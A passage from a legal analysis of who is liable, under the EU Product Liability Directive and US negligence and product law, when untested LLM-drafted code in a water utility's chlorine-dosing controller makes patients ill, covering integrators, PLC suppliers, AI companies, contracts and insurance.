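An integrator that uses a free library is also liable for the library's flaws. The directive exempts volunteers who develop open-source software outside any business, but it still covers a manufacturer that builds their code into a commercial product. The same would apply if the volunteers had used an LLM.

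### Proving the defect

A patient who sues the integrator must first show that the claim is plausible. The court can then order the integrator to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the integrator refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Dosing standing water all night would probably count as an obvious malfunction.

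Once the patient proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of that kind of defect, such as chlorine irritation of the throat and stomach. In technically difficult cases, the patient may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The integrator can try to rebut these presumptions.

The preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty. The patients in this case hardly need that help because the finished program contains no AI. A court's expert can load it into a PLC of the same type, hold down the reset button, stop a simulated flow and watch the pump run.

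The integrator has a defence if it proves that the best scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. What its own engineers knew makes no difference. The integrator cannot rely on the unpredictability of LLM mistakes, because the defect is in the program, and anyone can find it by working through 16 cases on paper. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summary of national laws, the defence is unavailable in Finland, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering.

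Another defence is that the defect probably arose after the handover, for example because the utility's engineers edited the program. This defence is weaker for an integrator with a maintenance contract. A manufacturer that can still update its software remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by the lack of a necessary safety update.

### The PLC supplier

The PLC was not defective, because it ran the program it was given. The supplier would be liable if an intruder had instead exploited a memory error in the AI-written web server and raised the chlorine set point.

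A court must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when assessing a defect, so a vulnerability can make the PLC a defective product. The intruder's crime does not reduce the supplier's liability to the patients. If the supplier had issued a fix that the utility ignored, the supplier could not be blamed for a missing update, but the patients could still argue that the PLC was defective when it was sold because it already contained the model's mistake. The preamble does not settle which argument should prevail when someone other than the injured people failed to install the fix.

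Many PLCs run for more than ten years, which is longer than their supplier's liability usually lasts. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the supplier places the product on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A patient who falls ill because of a flaw in a 12-year-old PLC would usually have no claim against its supplier under the directive, although the utility would still be liable for the water.

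### The AI company

The directive treats an AI system as software and its provider as a manufacturer. The coding assistant is therefore a product. It is not part of the PLC or the dosing program, so the AI company is not liable as the maker of a component. The patients would have to show that the assistant itself was defective.

The AI company would argue that everyone knows AI assistants make mistakes, and that its instructions tell engineers to check the code. Under the directive, however, a warning does not make a defective product safe, and manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration. The integrator's failure to check the code would not reduce the AI company's liability to the patients. But a court would still have to decide what safety the public may expect from a tool that drafts code for professional engineers, and it could reasonably find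 that the safety depends on the engineer's review.

An automation manufacturer that sells an assistant under its own name counts as the assistant's manufacturer, even if another company built the model. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same result for AI agents in general, with the seller strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

Another EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have made claims against AI companies easier. The European Commission's 2022 proposal covered claims based on fault and included rules on disclosing evidence and a presumption that a provider's fault caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new proposal.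 *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

The withdrawn proposal would have changed little in this case because its disclosure rules were for high-risk AI systems. An ordinary coding assistant is not high-risk, and the dosing program is not an AI system.

### Which countries are ready

Member states have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Northern Ireland has the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany has since finished, with its parliament passing the new act on 8 October and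 publishing it on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

If a country misses the deadline, patients generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company such as the integrator, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. Patients may be able to rely on the directive against a public body. In *Foster v British Gas* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that a public body can include a company that provides a public service under state control and has special powers to do so. A city-owned water utility could meet that description.

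The directive leaves member states little room to be stricter or more lenient, but Reed Smith found differences in their drafts. For example, the wording in Finland's and Sweden's drafts could make it easier for patients to benefit from the presumption for technically difficult cases.

### The utility's own losses

The utility's €900,000 is a business loss, so the utility has to recover it under its contract with the integrator. German law, for instance, makes a contractor pay damages for defective work unless the contractor proves it was not at fault. An integrator that loaded AI-written code without testing the reset button would find that hard to prove.

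How much the utility recovers from the integrator usually depends on the liability cap. If the contract limits all claims to the contract price, the utility recovers €80,000. The utility also has to pay the patients €300,000, which the directive does not allow any contract to reduce. The cap may also limit the utility's right to recover that €300,000 from the integrator, depending on the cap's wording and national law. If it does, the utility recovers less than 7 percent of its total cost of €1.2 million.

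National law can override a contract's liability cap. German courts don't let standard terms exclude liability for gross negligence, even between businesses. Even an individually negotiated cap does not protect a contractor who caused the damage intentionally.

The integrator would have even less success against the AI company. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 gave the customer whatever rights the company had in the output, supplied the service without a warranty that the output was correct, and limited liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. For this integrator, that is €2,400. Both companies offered an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's costs if somebody else sues, for claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property, but not for injuries.

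OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, without human review. An engineer who reads and tests a dosing program before loading it complies with this rule, but an integrator that lets an AI agent load code directly into a water works' controllers might not, and could then also be in breach of contract.

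The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally do not give a person copyright in what a model produces. Even if an integrator owns the output, a competitor may therefore be free to copy a routine that the integrator generated and barely changed.

Automation manufacturers' standard conditions also commonly exclude liability for lost production. Rockwell warns that its assistant may display inaccurate information, which would help it defend against a claim by a customer who relied on the output without reading it.

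### The same accident in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the directive. State law governs most claims, and most of the patients' claims would be for negligence. The patients would have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injuries.

Courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, following Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the flow stops twice a month, and the button is stuck in one stop out of 10,000. Over 15 years there would be 360 stops and a 3.6 percent chance of the accident. With losses of €1.2 million, the expected harm is about €43,000. Checking 16 cases might cost €500, so skipping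 the check would be negligent even if the true probability were fifty times lower.

Following industry practice is evidence of care but does not rule out negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs carried them. An integrator that approves AI-written code after a quick read can likewise be negligent even if most integrators do the same.

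Strict product liability is less certain in the United States than in Europe, because American courts disagree on whether software is a product. They have often treated software written for one customer as a service, which would favour the integrator. The usual starting point is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be one.

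In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, as far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. This was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, but it suggests how people harmed by AI-written code might sue the maker of a coding assistant. They would have to challenge the assistant's design, such as the lack of a warning before it loads untested code, and not just the faulty code it wrote.

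The economic loss rule would be an obstacle for the utility. It usually prevents a business from using tort law to recover purely financial losses caused by a failed product, so the business has to rely on its contract. The US Supreme Court adopted the rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship* (1986), and most states have a version of it. Damage to other property is an exception, so the utility could argue that the chlorine ruined the water in its pipes. Some courts would answer that contaminated water is exactly the risk that a dosing contract allocates.

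Proving gross negligence can also let a customer get around a contract's limits on liability. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta's claim of gross negligence to proceed, noting that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. The claim did not involve AI, but the same reasoning would apply to an integrator that installed AI-generated code at a waterworks without testing it first.

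Some laws and bills address AI liability directly. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, a bill from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and allow people to sue their makers under federal law. The RISE Act, a bill from June 2025, would instead protect AI developers from some lawsuits when a professional used the tool.

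### What insurers and contracts now need to cover

The integrator's liability insurance may pay the patients, but its policy might exclude this accident. Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One applies to a company's products and completed work. It is unclear whether an injury caused by an ordinary program that an LLM drafted "arises out of" generative AI, but American courts often read that phrase broadly. A generation record could then help the insurer refuse the claim.

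In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns that the new act can leave gaps in businesses' cover and urges insurance brokers to review existing policies. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and professional liability insurance against the directive's wider scope. For a water works, the gap is often between policies. Cyber insurance commonly excludes bodily injury, and general liability insurance may exclude cyberattacks, so an intruder who raises the chlorine dose can cause a loss that neither covers.

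Reed Smith's other advice is to check who bears responsibility for software updates, and which information the parties have to share if somebody sues. For the dosing contract, these clauses would have made the most difference:

| Clause | Effect in this case |
|---|---|
| The cap does not apply to money the utility pays to injured people | The utility can recover the €300,000 |
| The integrator discloses its use of AI and keeps the generation record | The utility can trace the fault and find the same mistake elsewhere |
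| A named engineer tests the program against the utility's written rules | The utility can prove a breach without arguing about the assistant |
| The integrator's insurer confirms that the policy covers AI-written code | An €80,000 contract has more behind it than the integrator's own assets |
| Neither party deletes logs or program versions after an incident | A court can establish which program was running |

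A small integrator that accepts unlimited liability may be unable to pay, so a separate, higher cap for injuries, set at the limit of its insurance, is usually a better compromise.

### What the records prove

Under strict liability, evidence of careful work does not protect a manufacturer from liability for a defective product. The integrator's records are more useful for establishing what happened and in the later dispute between the companies.

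An expert would first compare the hash of the program in the PLC with the hash at handover. If they match, the integrator cannot blame a later edit by the utility. If they differ, the integrator has good initial evidence that the defect arose after handover. The plant's logs can show that the flow stopped at 11 p.m. and that the reset input stayed on until morning. That puts part of the fault on the utility, because somebody should have noticed the stuck button.

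The generation record shows what the integrator asked for. If the utility required the pump to stop when there was no flow, and the engineer left that out of the instructions, the mistake was the engineer's. If the requirement never mentioned flow, the integrator can argue that the utility shares the blame, though an experienced integrator might have been expected to ask. The record may also show that a 600-line program was approved in 40 seconds, which could support a finding of gross negligence rather than ordinary negligence.

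A proof can also count both for and against the integrator in a negligence case. If the integrator has a valid proof that the pump is off whenever `Fault` is set, that is some evidence of care. It is also evidence that the integrator had the tools to check the right property and checked another one. A certificate for the supplier's development process is even less informative about the accident, since the laboratory never saw the dosing program.

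The directive gives companies mixed incentives to keep records. If a company withholds evidence, its product is presumed defective, but a company that never created a record has nothing to withhold. Keeping no records is still a poor strategy, because the integrator would then have no evidence to rebut the other presumptions. Reed Smith adds that in many member states a company's messages to its in-house lawyers are not protected from disclosure.

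### Who should pay

Liability is meant to compensate people and to make accidents less frequent. To reduce accidents, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With AI-written code, who that is depends on the kind of flaw.

In the reset button accident, the integrator or the utility is liable. The integrator could have checked 16 cases, and the utility could have written one rule about flow and asked to see the test. The AI company did not know that the plant had a reset button that could stick. A better model might have avoided the mistake, but the integrator would still have needed to check the code, because no model is reliable enough to make that unnecessary. Making the AI company pay for this accident would also raise the price of the assistant for careful integrators, who would then be subsidising careless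 ones.

Putting all liability on those who deploy the code works less well for flaws that reviewers can't reasonably find, such as harmful code from a poisoned model. The integrator can avoid models of unknown origin, but only the model's maker can protect its training data and investigate reports of tampering. The maker can also prevent harm at lower cost when its model keeps writing a memory error into many companies' firmware after customers have reported it. Capping the maker's liability at 12 months' fees gives it little reason to act in these cases. Making it liable for flaws that it knew about, or that came from its own security failures, would give it more reason to do so.

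A safe harbour would protect companies that followed a recognised standard. Since 2018, Ohio has let a business whose security programme conforms to a framework such as NIST's use that as a defence in some data breach lawsuits. Supporters argue that this rewards good practice and gives small companies certainty. But the value of a safe harbour depends on the standard. An integrator can follow part 2-4 of IEC 62443 completely and still deliver the program that made sixty people ill. A safe harbour based on it would take away the integrator's reason to check the 16 cases.

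The RISE Act would base an AI developer's protection from liability on what it publishes about its model, and leave the professional responsible for using the model properly. That gives the right result for the reset button. It fits a poisoned model less well, since an engineer can read all the documentation and still be unable to detect the tampering.

In the European Union, a member state could not use a safe harbour to reduce the patients' claims, because the directive forbids more lenient national rules. The directive's closest equivalent is a defence for a company whose product was defective because it complied with legal requirements. That defence would not apply here, because no law requires a reset button to override a flow interlock. A safe harbour could still limit what the utility recovers from the integrator. It would be more useful for that purpose if it required evidence about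 the program itself, such as a proof that the program has the properties the utility specified and a log of tests that somebody else ran.
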